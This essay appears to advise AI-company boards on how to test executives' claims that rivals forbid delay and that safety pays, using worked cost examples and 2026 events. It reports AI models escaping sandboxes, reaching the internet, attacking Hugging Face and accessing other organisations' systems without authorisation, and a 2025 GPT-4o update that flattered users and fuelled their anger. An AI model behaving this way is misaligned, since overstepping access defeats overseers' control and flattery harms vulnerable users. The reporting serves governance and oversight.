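Sales are the easiest to estimate. Some customers will go elsewhere, but others will simply buy a month later, and a customer with an annual contract may not notice the delay. The company must also be able to serve the customers it hopes to win. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because its Astra model was using so much computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company in that position would gain few new subscribers by launching another model that needs a lot of computing capacity in the same week.

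A delay's effect on the company's technical lead depends on which work has to wait. Withholding a finished model from customers does not stop researchers from building the next one, although the company may lose some income and user feedback. Withholding it from the researchers slows them down, because they increasingly use AI in their work.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has modelled some of these delays. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives its results. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how a waiting period would affect when superintelligence arrives.

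| What waits | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model, for six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | None given |
| Use of every new model in AI research, for 14 days | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
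| The same, for 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months later, and 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Delaying it has little effect in the forecasting model because other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and all these numbers are uncertain. Even if the true figure were four times as high, a six-week delay would set technical progress back by less than two weeks.

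The claim about influence is harder to test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in those practices. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, but concedes in a footnote that it also works to some extent for others.

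A company that falls a few weeks behind can probably still influence its rivals' policies. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy. It also acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly shaped its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, although Meta was not leading the field at the time.

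The figures on close competition also give some support for a delay. If the companies are only a few months apart and often change places, a company that loses the lead has a fair chance of regaining it. Executives who say the loss would be permanent this time usually argue that AI is speeding up AI research, so the leader's advantage could grow by itself. That is possible. If it has begun, the gap between the leader and the next company should be widening, and a board can check this in dated benchmark scores.

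### When a delay pays for itself

Suppose a delay would cost the company $300 million in sales and add 10% to the chance of losing a further $2 billion, perhaps because a large customer would sign with a rival. Ten per cent of $2 billion is $200 million, so the expected cost is $500 million. Suppose also that testers are looking for a fault that would do $20 billion of harm. The delay is worth its cost if

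chance of finding and fixing the fault × $20 billion > $500 million,

which means that the chance must exceed 2.5%.

That chance is smaller than the chance that the model is dangerous, because the model must have a fault that would cause the harm if left unfixed, and the extra time must be enough to find and fix it. If testers put the chance of such a fault at 10%, and think four more weeks would give them a 25% chance of finding and fixing it, the combined chance is 2.5% and the board could reasonably decide either way. If that 25% were 50%, the combined chance would be 5% and the expected benefit of $1 billion would be twice the cost.

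Management normally supplies every input. The sales team estimates the lost sales, the strategy team the chance of losing the large customer, and the safety team the rest. The board can change one number at a time to see which ones matter.

| Change to the example | Expected cost of delay | Chance needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500m | 2.5% |
| Two-thirds of the lost sales come back later | $300m | 1.5% |
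| The delay adds 2% to the chance of the $2bn loss | $340m | 1.7% |
| The delay adds 30% to that chance | $900m | 4.5% |
| The fault would do $5bn of harm | $500m | 10% |
| The fault would do $100bn of harm | $500m | 0.5% |
| Only a tenth of the $20bn counts, because the company would pay no more than that | $500m | 25% |

An executive can make the change in the last row without mentioning it, by calculating only what the fault would cost the company. Directors of a PBC also have to consider the people who would bear the other $18 billion.

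The sales figure often reflects a similar unstated choice. Sales are not profit. If serving those customers would have cost $120 million, the company loses only $180 million by not having them.

Very large market estimates can distort the estimated cost of delay. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was promoting an estimate of $30 trillion for its total possible market. If a delay adds just 0.1% to the chance of losing 1% of such a market, the expected loss is $300 million, as much as all the lost sales in the example. Nobody can tell a chance of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. Safety staff can inflate expected losses in the same way by citing a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, so the board should ask both sides where their small probabilities came from.

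Working backwards from the decision often helps. If the testers' figure is 4%, the expected benefit of the delay is $800 million, and the delay is worth it unless it adds more than 25% to the chance of the $2 billion loss. The board can then ask the executive to show that the added chance is above 25%, which is a much narrower question than whether the company can wait. Somebody who gains nothing from the launch should check the answer.

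A board should also repeat the calculation for each extra week of testing, because testers usually find the easiest faults first, so a month's delay may be worth its cost when six months' would not. The company may be able to recover some of the revenue by selling the model to a few hundred vetted customers while testing continues. Where the possible harm is mass death, many directors will refuse to put a price on it, but they can still calculate what a fixed safety standard costs the company.

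### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, and Anthropic announced a delay in November. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first paused development over safety in August.

| | What stopped | Stated reason | Cost, as the company described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be "Critical" for hacking | "Great cost and delays to frontier research" |
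| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | A competitive cost, with no figure |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Better security for the model's weights, and better alignment | A "very substantial" delay, with no figure |

OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring adds a lasting overhead of roughly 20% to the computing power of the work it monitors. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted Anthropic's delay and that the company would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

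These cases refute the most extreme version of the claim, that any delay is fatal. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back Astra. By September 11, Astra was out, and so many people were using it that OpenAI was turning away new Pro subscribers.

The cost of the delay is much harder to estimate. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it would have earned by launching in early August, or which business customers chose a rival in the meantime. Companies are also more likely to pause when doing so would hurt their business little, so the pauses that happened may have done less damage than the ones executives refused would have. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had already lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems when Anthropic announced its delay. A six-week delay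 would probably hurt a company more if its rival were working at full speed.

Another reader asked whether Anthropic had given up anything. The company might have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training. An outsider can't settle this, but Anthropic's directors could in an afternoon by comparing the training schedule from before the decision with the one that replaced it.

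Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, as Parekh notes. This is weak evidence that investors thought the company could tolerate the delay, because they were reacting to a long essay with several other proposals, and the shares had been moving sharply since the company went public.

The pauses also give some evidence on whether extra time reduces harm. OpenAI strengthened its research systems in August, but an agent still got out on September 20, so two weeks had not been enough. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes the faults OpenAI found by setting its own models to attack its defences. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

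Amodei had made a similar point in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that current models offer plenty to study. A board can apply this by asking the safety team to list what it would do with four more weeks. If the team has nothing to list, the executive is probably right that a delay would achieve little.

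A board learns the most from a pause if it writes down its predictions first. Anthropic's directors could record now how many customers, staff and weeks of research they expect to lose to the delay, and compare those predictions with the actual losses in the spring. They would then have evidence for their next decision that isn't available from any public source.

### When the lead might pass to someone less careful

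Some executives oppose a delay even though they accept that it would make their own model safer. They argue that if a careful company slows down alone, a careless one may take the lead and build a more dangerous model than the careful company would have. This is a serious argument because it doesn't depend on anyone putting profit before safety.

A comment under StanislavKrym's post illustrates this tradeoff with hypothetical numbers. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if the careful company gets there first by moving quickly, and 60% of the time if someone else does. Suppose also that a delay would raise the 80% to 85% if the company kept its lead, but that it would lose the lead with probability q. The overall chance of a good outcome with the delay is then 85% − 25% × q, which is better than 80% as long as q is below 20%. If the delay would raise the 80% only to 81%, q has to be below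 about 5% for the delay to improve the odds.

So even on this view, the board needs to know how likely the delay is to change who leads. If six weeks without pretraining sets the company back only days, q may well be small. The company would lose a full six weeks of progress only if all its research stopped, and even that would be about an eighth to a quarter of the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei says US companies lead Chinese models.

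The argument also assumes that the rival is less careful. Executives at two companies can each say this about the other, and if both boards believe them, both companies will speed up. Before accepting the claim, a board should have an outsider compare the companies on the same practices, such as how they secure their models' weights and what they monitor.

Hurrying has another drawback, which the numbers above leave out. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the best current safety practices are far from good enough, which makes this a bad trade. If he is right, a careful company that rushes lowers everyone's chance of a good outcome, including its own.

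### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI has written a form of the race argument into its policy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to meet four conditions:

- It will first confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed.
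- It will publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It will assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It will keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This clause drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) noted. It has some logic, because OpenAI's filters prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But a second unprotected model still adds risk, because it may be better at the task or easier to reach, and the rival might later withdraw its own. The clause also doesn't specify how much more protective than the rival OpenAI must be. If several companies had such clauses, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, which would weaken safeguards across the industry.

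The clause is narrower than the claim executives usually make. It applies only once a rival has released a system, so a rumour of a launch is not enough. It also permits a change in safeguards but does not excuse anyone from completing a test. If management relies on it, directors can ask for the evidence about the rival's model, the written risk assessment, the comparison of safeguards and the public statement. Without a public statement, OpenAI has not met its own conditions.

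Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew a promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them. The February version still provided for a delay when Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was well ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

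Under a policy like that, the size of the lead matters for safety as well as for business. An executive who tells the board that the lead is small also removes the company's reason to wait, so someone outside the team that wants to continue should measure the lead.

Anthropic's November delay shows that a company can slow down without a rule forcing it to. In the same essay, Amodei rejected a general pause but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That is a statement of intent, and the board would have to judge for itself whether that condition had been met.

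### Whether everyone could slow down together

An executive who says no agreement could slow everyone may mean that none exists yet. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories said the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

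Since then the heads of the leading companies have said they want something similar. Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with China. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Siddiqui reports that, at a staff meeting at about the same time, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

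On November 30, both OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety improves. Before passing each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, beginning with how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not specified the first limit or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Amodei proposes a law that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own.

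There are good reasons to doubt that any of this will happen soon. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, and competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an agreement among US companies would not be enough. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

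Karpf doubts that the industry should set its own pace at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A company in the lead may gain from rules that keep competitors from overtaking it, so directors should remember that executives can have a commercial reason to favour an agreement as well as to oppose one.

If the main rivals agreed to wait too, the large customer in the example would have nowhere better to go, and most of the other sales would be delayed rather than lost. If the expected cost of delay fell from $500 million to $100 million, a 0.5% chance of catching the fault would be enough to justify it. A board that hears "we can't slow down alone" should therefore ask what management has done to get rivals to slow down too, and get its own legal advice on what the company may discuss with them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published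 plans for coordination, so their executives would have difficulty telling directors that it is impossible.

### Who can judge the race

Testing this claim takes competitive intelligence, forecasting and technical judgement of other companies' models, and one person seldom has all of them.

A specialist in competitive intelligence can learn a great deal about rivals from customers, job advertisements, public filings and cloud computing prices. The specialist must also avoid using trade secrets, which may include a new recruit's knowledge of a former employer's launch plans. The board should see the source and age of each fact about a rival, and should count five executives who have heard the same rumour as one source.

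The board should get forecasts of rivals' releases from someone whose past forecasts have been scored for accuracy and whose bonus does not depend on the company's own launch. It can ask for a probability and a date, such as a 30% chance that a named rival releases a comparable model by March 1, and later add the result to the forecaster's record. Directors who have worked in drug development or computer chips may help, because they have seen many competitors announce dates and miss them.

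Whether a rival's model is "comparable" is a technical judgement. An engineer should run the rival's latest released model on the tasks that the company's own customers pay for, since a model that leads on public benchmarks can still be worse at a specific task such as reading insurance claims. The engineer can also judge whether a reported breakthrough is plausible and how long the company would need to reproduce it. The engineer can't test a rival's unreleased model, so the report should give a range of dates for it instead of a single one.

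## The claim that safety and commercial goals coincide

Management may reassure directors that safety costs the company nothing in the end, because safe products sell better and unsafe ones drive customers away. Directors who believe this have no reason to look for conflicts between safety and commercial goals, or to ask which one the company usually puts first. An executive who says that rivals leave no time for more testing at least admits that testing has a commercial downside.

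### Three claims that sound alike

"Safety is good for business" can mean any of these:

- Customers value some safety properties.
- More safety raises profit over the long run.
- The board never has to choose between safety and profit.

Evidence that customers value safety does not prove that a board never has to choose between safety and commercial goals, though executives often present it as if it did. Suppose a bank refuses to buy an AI agent that might leak its records, so the AI company spends money on preventing leaks and wins the contract. That would show that one customer will pay for one kind of safety. But the same bank would probably pay nothing for a filter that stops a stranger from designing a pathogen, because its staff never ask about pathogens and the filter may occasionally block a harmless question. Most of the people the filter protects are not customers.

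Even if the claim about long-run profit is true, the board can face a conflict every quarter. A safety programme that costs $500 million now and prevents $2 billion of losses over ten years is a good investment, but it makes this year's results worse. Executives who expect to leave within three years may never see the benefit.

The claim that the board never has to choose between safety and commercial goals is the easiest of management's claims to refute, because one counterexample is enough. It also does the most damage if it is wrong, because it lets directors avoid a decision that someone else then makes.

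### The evidence that safety pays

There is good evidence that some kinds of safety are good for business. Businesses are giving AI agents access to their code, records and customers, so they want those agents to be reliable and secure. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes argues that a failure can do more damage as agents gain autonomy. Investors could lose money through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or lost trust among business customers.

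Legal costs are becoming more serious. On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Meta had agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over child safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against OpenAI in two days, including five from private plaintiffs. A director should compare these legal costs with what a company earned from the conduct that led to them. Even a very large settlement may leave the conduct profitable, especially if the company pays it years later.

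Anthropic has long argued that safety and commercial success reinforce each other. It says that safety research produces models businesses trust, that those businesses' payments fund research on the most capable models, and that a successful company has more influence over rivals and governments. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the last part of this argument. Rolfes agrees that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. The company's financial results are also strong, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

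Anthropic could have grown just as much even if its customers cared nothing about safety. Its models may be better at programming, which businesses pay a lot for. It may have concentrated on business customers at the right time, or secured computing power when others could not. Its growth therefore doesn't test the claim. Weak results are just as ambiguous. Lost trust, for example, is only one possible explanation for OpenAI's revenue shortfall (covered in the next section).

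A company can separate these explanations better using its own records. Sales staff can count how often a safety feature decided a contract, preferably from what customers wrote at the time. They can also check whether cancellations rose after a safety failure. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If customers had chosen Anthropic mainly for its safety, more than usual should have left or asked for new terms in the following months.

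OpenAI's experience that summer counts somewhat against this argument. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, more people wanted Pro subscriptions than the company could serve. This is only weak evidence that safety failures don't hurt sales, because individual subscribers may care less about such an incident than large businesses, which also take longer to switch.

Anthropic has told investors that its position on safety could be costly. Its stock-market filing warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another warning, that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers list almost every conceivable problem in such filings, so the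 warnings are weak evidence of how likely the costs are. Still, executives who sign them can't also tell the board that safety never costs anything. Anthropic's directors could ask whether its position on safety has already lost it any business, and how much.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, some shareholders bought shares expecting the company to behave more like an ordinary business than its executives intend. They may object the first time the board makes an expensive decision for the sake of safety.

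### Harm that other people bear

The main reason to expect safety and commercial goals to conflict is that an AI company doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. The usual example is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' laundry, which neither the factory nor its customers pay to clean. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff had to deal with the attack even though they had no part in the evaluation that led to it.

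Suppose releasing a company's finished model today would cause an expected $1.6 billion in harm. Each month of further testing costs the company $90 million and halves the remaining expected harm. The company would bear a quarter of any harm through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, and outsiders would bear the rest.

| Month of testing | Expected harm left afterwards | Harm avoided that month | Company's share of the harm avoided | Who gains from the month, at a cost of $90m? |
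|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $800m | $800m | $200m | Company and society |
| Second | $400m | $400m | $100m | Company and society |
| Third | $200m | $200m | $50m | Society only |
| Fourth | $100m | $100m | $25m | Society only |
| Fifth | $50m | $50m | $12.5m | Neither |

The company gains from two months of testing, while society as a whole, including the company, gains from four. Extending testing from two months to four would cost the company $180 million and save it $75 million in harm, leaving it $105 million worse off and outsiders $225 million better off.

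Safety and commercial goals do coincide for the first two months of testing. An executive could give the board a long, accurate list of tests that paid for themselves, but it would be no evidence about the third month, because the company finds the profitable tests first. Directors should ask about the last test the company decided not to run.

Lawsuits can bring the two goals closer together by making the company pay for more of the harm. In this example, the company would gain from a third month if it bore more than 45% of the harm, since 45% of $200 million is $90 million. It would gain from the fourth only if it bore more than 90%. Courts are unlikely to make it bear that much, because some victims can't prove what caused their injury, others never learn they were injured, and no company can pay out more than it has.

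A supporter of faster release could object that the example leaves out what the public loses while the company waits, such as the chance to use the model to find a treatment or learn a skill. If each month of delay costs the public $120 million in lost benefits, the total monthly cost is $210 million, which is more than the $200 million of harm avoided by the third month of testing. Two months of testing would then be best for society as well as for the company. This is a reasonable argument, but an executive who makes it should have to estimate those benefits and explain why a competitor's model would not provide most of them.

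### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI had to choose between what its product measurements showed and what some of its own testers felt. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes that choice unusually frankly.

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI regularly updated the model's personality using reinforcement learning, with a mixture of reward signals that scored its answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them.

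The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

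| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | The update went ahead | They mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
| A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares results | Users seemed to like it | OpenAI treated this as a reason to launch |
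| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly" off | They had an impression but no measurement |

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the experts' doubts, but launched it because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The release was complete on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

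The A/B test could not have shown that the update was good for users, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose, using invented percentages, that users prefer an update 60% of the time when its behaviour is sound and 90% of the time when it has become more flattering. Hearing that users preferred the update should then lower a director's confidence that it was sound from 70% to 61%.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That explanation is plausible but makes the mistake sound technical. Later reporting suggests commercial metrics played a larger part.

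### What came out later

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in an A/B test were more likely to return daily to the winning version, known internally as HH. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees, however, said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both could be true if the team discussed it informally and never entered it in the test results. But a director who read only OpenAI's account would think the testers had little more than a vague feeling. The channel's messages and their dates would show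 how specific the warning was and who read it before the launch.

Although OpenAI had described the version it restored, called GG, as having "more balanced responses", GG was also sycophantic in a less obvious way. The company kept it because going back to an even earlier version would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI took only days to fix the sycophancy that users were ridiculing, but GG remained the default for more than three months, until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

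Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases don't measure the harm from the April update, because the update was available for only a few days and it is hard to know how many people would have had a crisis anyway.

An executive could still use the episode to argue that the goals coincide, because users complained and the company quickly withdrew the update. But users in the trial had liked it, and later events are harder to reconcile with that argument. GPT-5 was less validating, and outside psychiatrists found it better at recognising mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his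 announcement set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI deserves some credit for releasing the safer model. Its spokesperson also made a fair point that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, so a rising return rate isn't evidence of harm by itself. But a company that watches only the return rate can't tell whether people come back for help or out of dependence. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which covers GPT-4o's retirement, argues that the model's tendency to form emotional bonds by mirroring and encouraging people made it both popular and dangerous.

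Plaintiffs go further and allege that OpenAI intended this. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of building GPT-4o to maximise engagement. The eight states cite the flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI wanted users to become dependent. These are allegations, and the post-mortems are consistent with OpenAI not understanding what it was rewarding. OpenAI replied to the states that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

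After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates with volunteers first and publish known limitations. These are sensible changes, but the company had made safety promises before. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts OpenAI's earlier commitment to "rigorous measurement" with its admission that it had no release test for sycophancy. Directors can check the new promises by asking for a list of every launch that OpenAI has delayed since May 2025 because of a model's behaviour, with the A/B test results for each.

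### A rule that assumes the goals conflict

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required directors of OpenAI Group PBC to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The requirement would be pointless if safety and profit always coincided. Not For Private Gain lists it among 20 concessions the two states secured and describes it as the most important.

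Under the rule, directors in the shared-harm example could weigh only the mission, so they would have no reason to stop after two months just because the third would lower profits. They might choose four months or more.

However, the rule applies only to "safety and security" issues, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets that phrase. The contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval rights isn't public either. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter, the committee's chair, took a broad view that included AI's effects on people's mental health along with weapons and cyberattacks, but his comments don't settle what the contract covers.

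Even if the rule had existed in April, it might not have covered that month's update. It would have under Kolter's interpretation, because a flattering model can harm vulnerable users. A narrower interpretation would treat the update as a change to a product's personality, which directors could have weighed like any other product decision. OpenAI's promise to treat such behaviour as launch-blocking "like we do other safety risks" supports Kolter's interpretation.

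Many decisions that affect safety are presented as growth goals, product plans or budgets. A target for daily users, a launch date or the division of computing power between teams can each determine how much testing a model gets. If management decides which papers count as safety and security papers, it also decides when directors may consider money. The board could keep that choice for itself by applying the rule against financial considerations whenever safety staff have asked for more time, money or computing power and management wants to refuse.

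An executive can also get around the rule without disputing its scope, by arguing that OpenAI needs revenue to carry out its mission, so a profitable launch serves the mission too. Sometimes this will be true. But if directors accept it for every launch, they will be considering shareholders' interests in the name of the mission, and the rule will have no effect. OpenAI's Charter gives them a reason to be sceptical, because it implies that the mission can succeed even if the business loses. It commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead.

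Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. That is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a breach, because directors can make a bad decision while thinking only of the mission. The minutes and board papers would be better evidence. If a board paper on a safety decision contains a revenue forecast, somebody should explain why.

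### Looking for the decisions that cost something

A board can begin by asking management for two lists: decisions in which the company chose safety at a commercial cost, and decisions in which it accepted more risk for a commercial benefit. Each entry should include the cost that staff expected at the time, because management could otherwise easily describe dropping a product that would have failed anyway as a sacrifice.

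If safety and commercial goals never conflict, the lists of decisions that favoured one over the other should both be empty. Executives will be proud of the decisions that favoured safety, such as the pauses of 2026, but those decisions disprove the claim that the board never has to choose. The list of decisions that favoured commercial goals is more important and will probably be incomplete. OpenAI's would have to include the April update. It might also include the plan, announced in October 2025, to allow erotic conversations for adults, since the company said it would ask a new expert council how this affects users' well-being.

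Management has little reason to complete that list, so the board should also get the safety team's requests and see what happened to them. Suppose the team made 40 requests in a year, and management granted 19 of the 20 that cost less than $1 million but only three of the 20 that cost more. Some expensive requests should be refused, so directors would need to read the 17 that management turned down. But the pattern would cast doubt on any claim by executives that they never put money before safety.

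#### Pay, staff and computing power

Budgets are harder to misrepresent than mission statements. Directors should start with executives' bonuses, because the board or its compensation committee approves the most important ones. Suppose the head of a product can earn $500,000 for raising the number of daily users by 5% and $50,000 for meeting safety goals. The company may sincerely want both, but it is offering ten times as much for growth. If an update is likely to achieve the growth but miss the safety goals, the executive would likely earn $450,000 more by releasing it than by holding it back to meet those goals.

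The size of the safety bonus also matters less if nobody ever loses it. Directors should look at the past few years of payments. If every executive received the full amount each time, including in years with serious incidents, the bonus was in effect part of their salary.

The board can compare how many people work on safety and on products, how fast each group is growing, and how many experienced people have left. Not For Private Gain cites considerable turnover among OpenAI's safety staff and notes that the head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. People leave for many reasons, so a director should talk to some of them before drawing conclusions. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although the PBC agreed to provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably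 needs.

Computing power may be the most revealing budget, because safety researchers and product teams compete for the same chips. The states suing OpenAI cite an unfulfilled pledge to give safety research a larger share. In July 2023 the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. That wording fixes the amount, so if the company's computing power grows tenfold, the pledge covers only 2% of the new total. A director should ask for the promise in its original wording, the chip-hours the safety team used, and the requests it had to drop.

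These figures can mislead, because a company can raise its safety budget by counting its spam filters as safety spending. Higher spending also doesn't guarantee better safety. Comparing the figures with what management promised is still useful, because management chose the promise itself.

#### What should get worse

Directors can also ask which product measurement would worsen if a safeguard worked. Safeguards that change how people use a product usually affect its measurements, though others, such as better locks on a data centre, cost money without affecting users.

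| Safeguard | What should get worse if it works | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Training against flattery | Ratings from people who wanted praise | Ratings rise and nobody can explain why |
| Reminders to take a break | Time spent in very long sessions | Long sessions are as common as before |
| Filters against dangerous requests | Complaints about wrongly refused questions | Biologists never notice the filter |
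| Human approval of an agent's risky actions | Tasks completed per hour | Approvers accept every action within seconds |

If management says a safeguard would not hurt any commercial results, either the safeguard is unusually good or management hasn't checked. The board should agree in advance how large a decline it will accept. For example, it might approve a less flattering model as long as daily use falls by no more than 3%. Without such a limit, the product team may see the decline a month later and quietly weaken the safeguard to reverse it.

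An average can hide the people a safeguard is meant to protect. OpenAI says that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That is reassuring about most teenagers, but a small number could still be spending five hours a day. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already unhappy may have used it more. Either way, the board needs separate figures for the heaviest users.

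Small trials can also miss rare harms. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about seven people in a trial of 10,000 typical users. An update could double that number to 14 without visibly changing the average rating, and an increase that small could easily be due to chance.

### Who can test this claim

Directors need someone who understands how pay changes behaviour. Specialists in executive pay are easy to hire, but many work for management and mainly compare bonuses with those at other companies. Someone who has seen targets go wrong would be a better choice. Wells Fargo's staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. A director who has dealt with a case like that will probably ask how a 5% growth goal could tempt a product team. Bankers such as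 Vélez and Vince may know this problem well, although Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The board also needs someone who has run A/B tests on a product with millions of users. That person can tell whether a trial was large enough, whether it ran long enough for the novelty to wear off, and which groups had results that were hidden by the average. People with this experience often come from companies that depend on user growth, so they may be accustomed to treating more use as success. It would help to pair them with someone who studies the harm in question, such as a psychiatrist when the product is a chatbot that people confide in.

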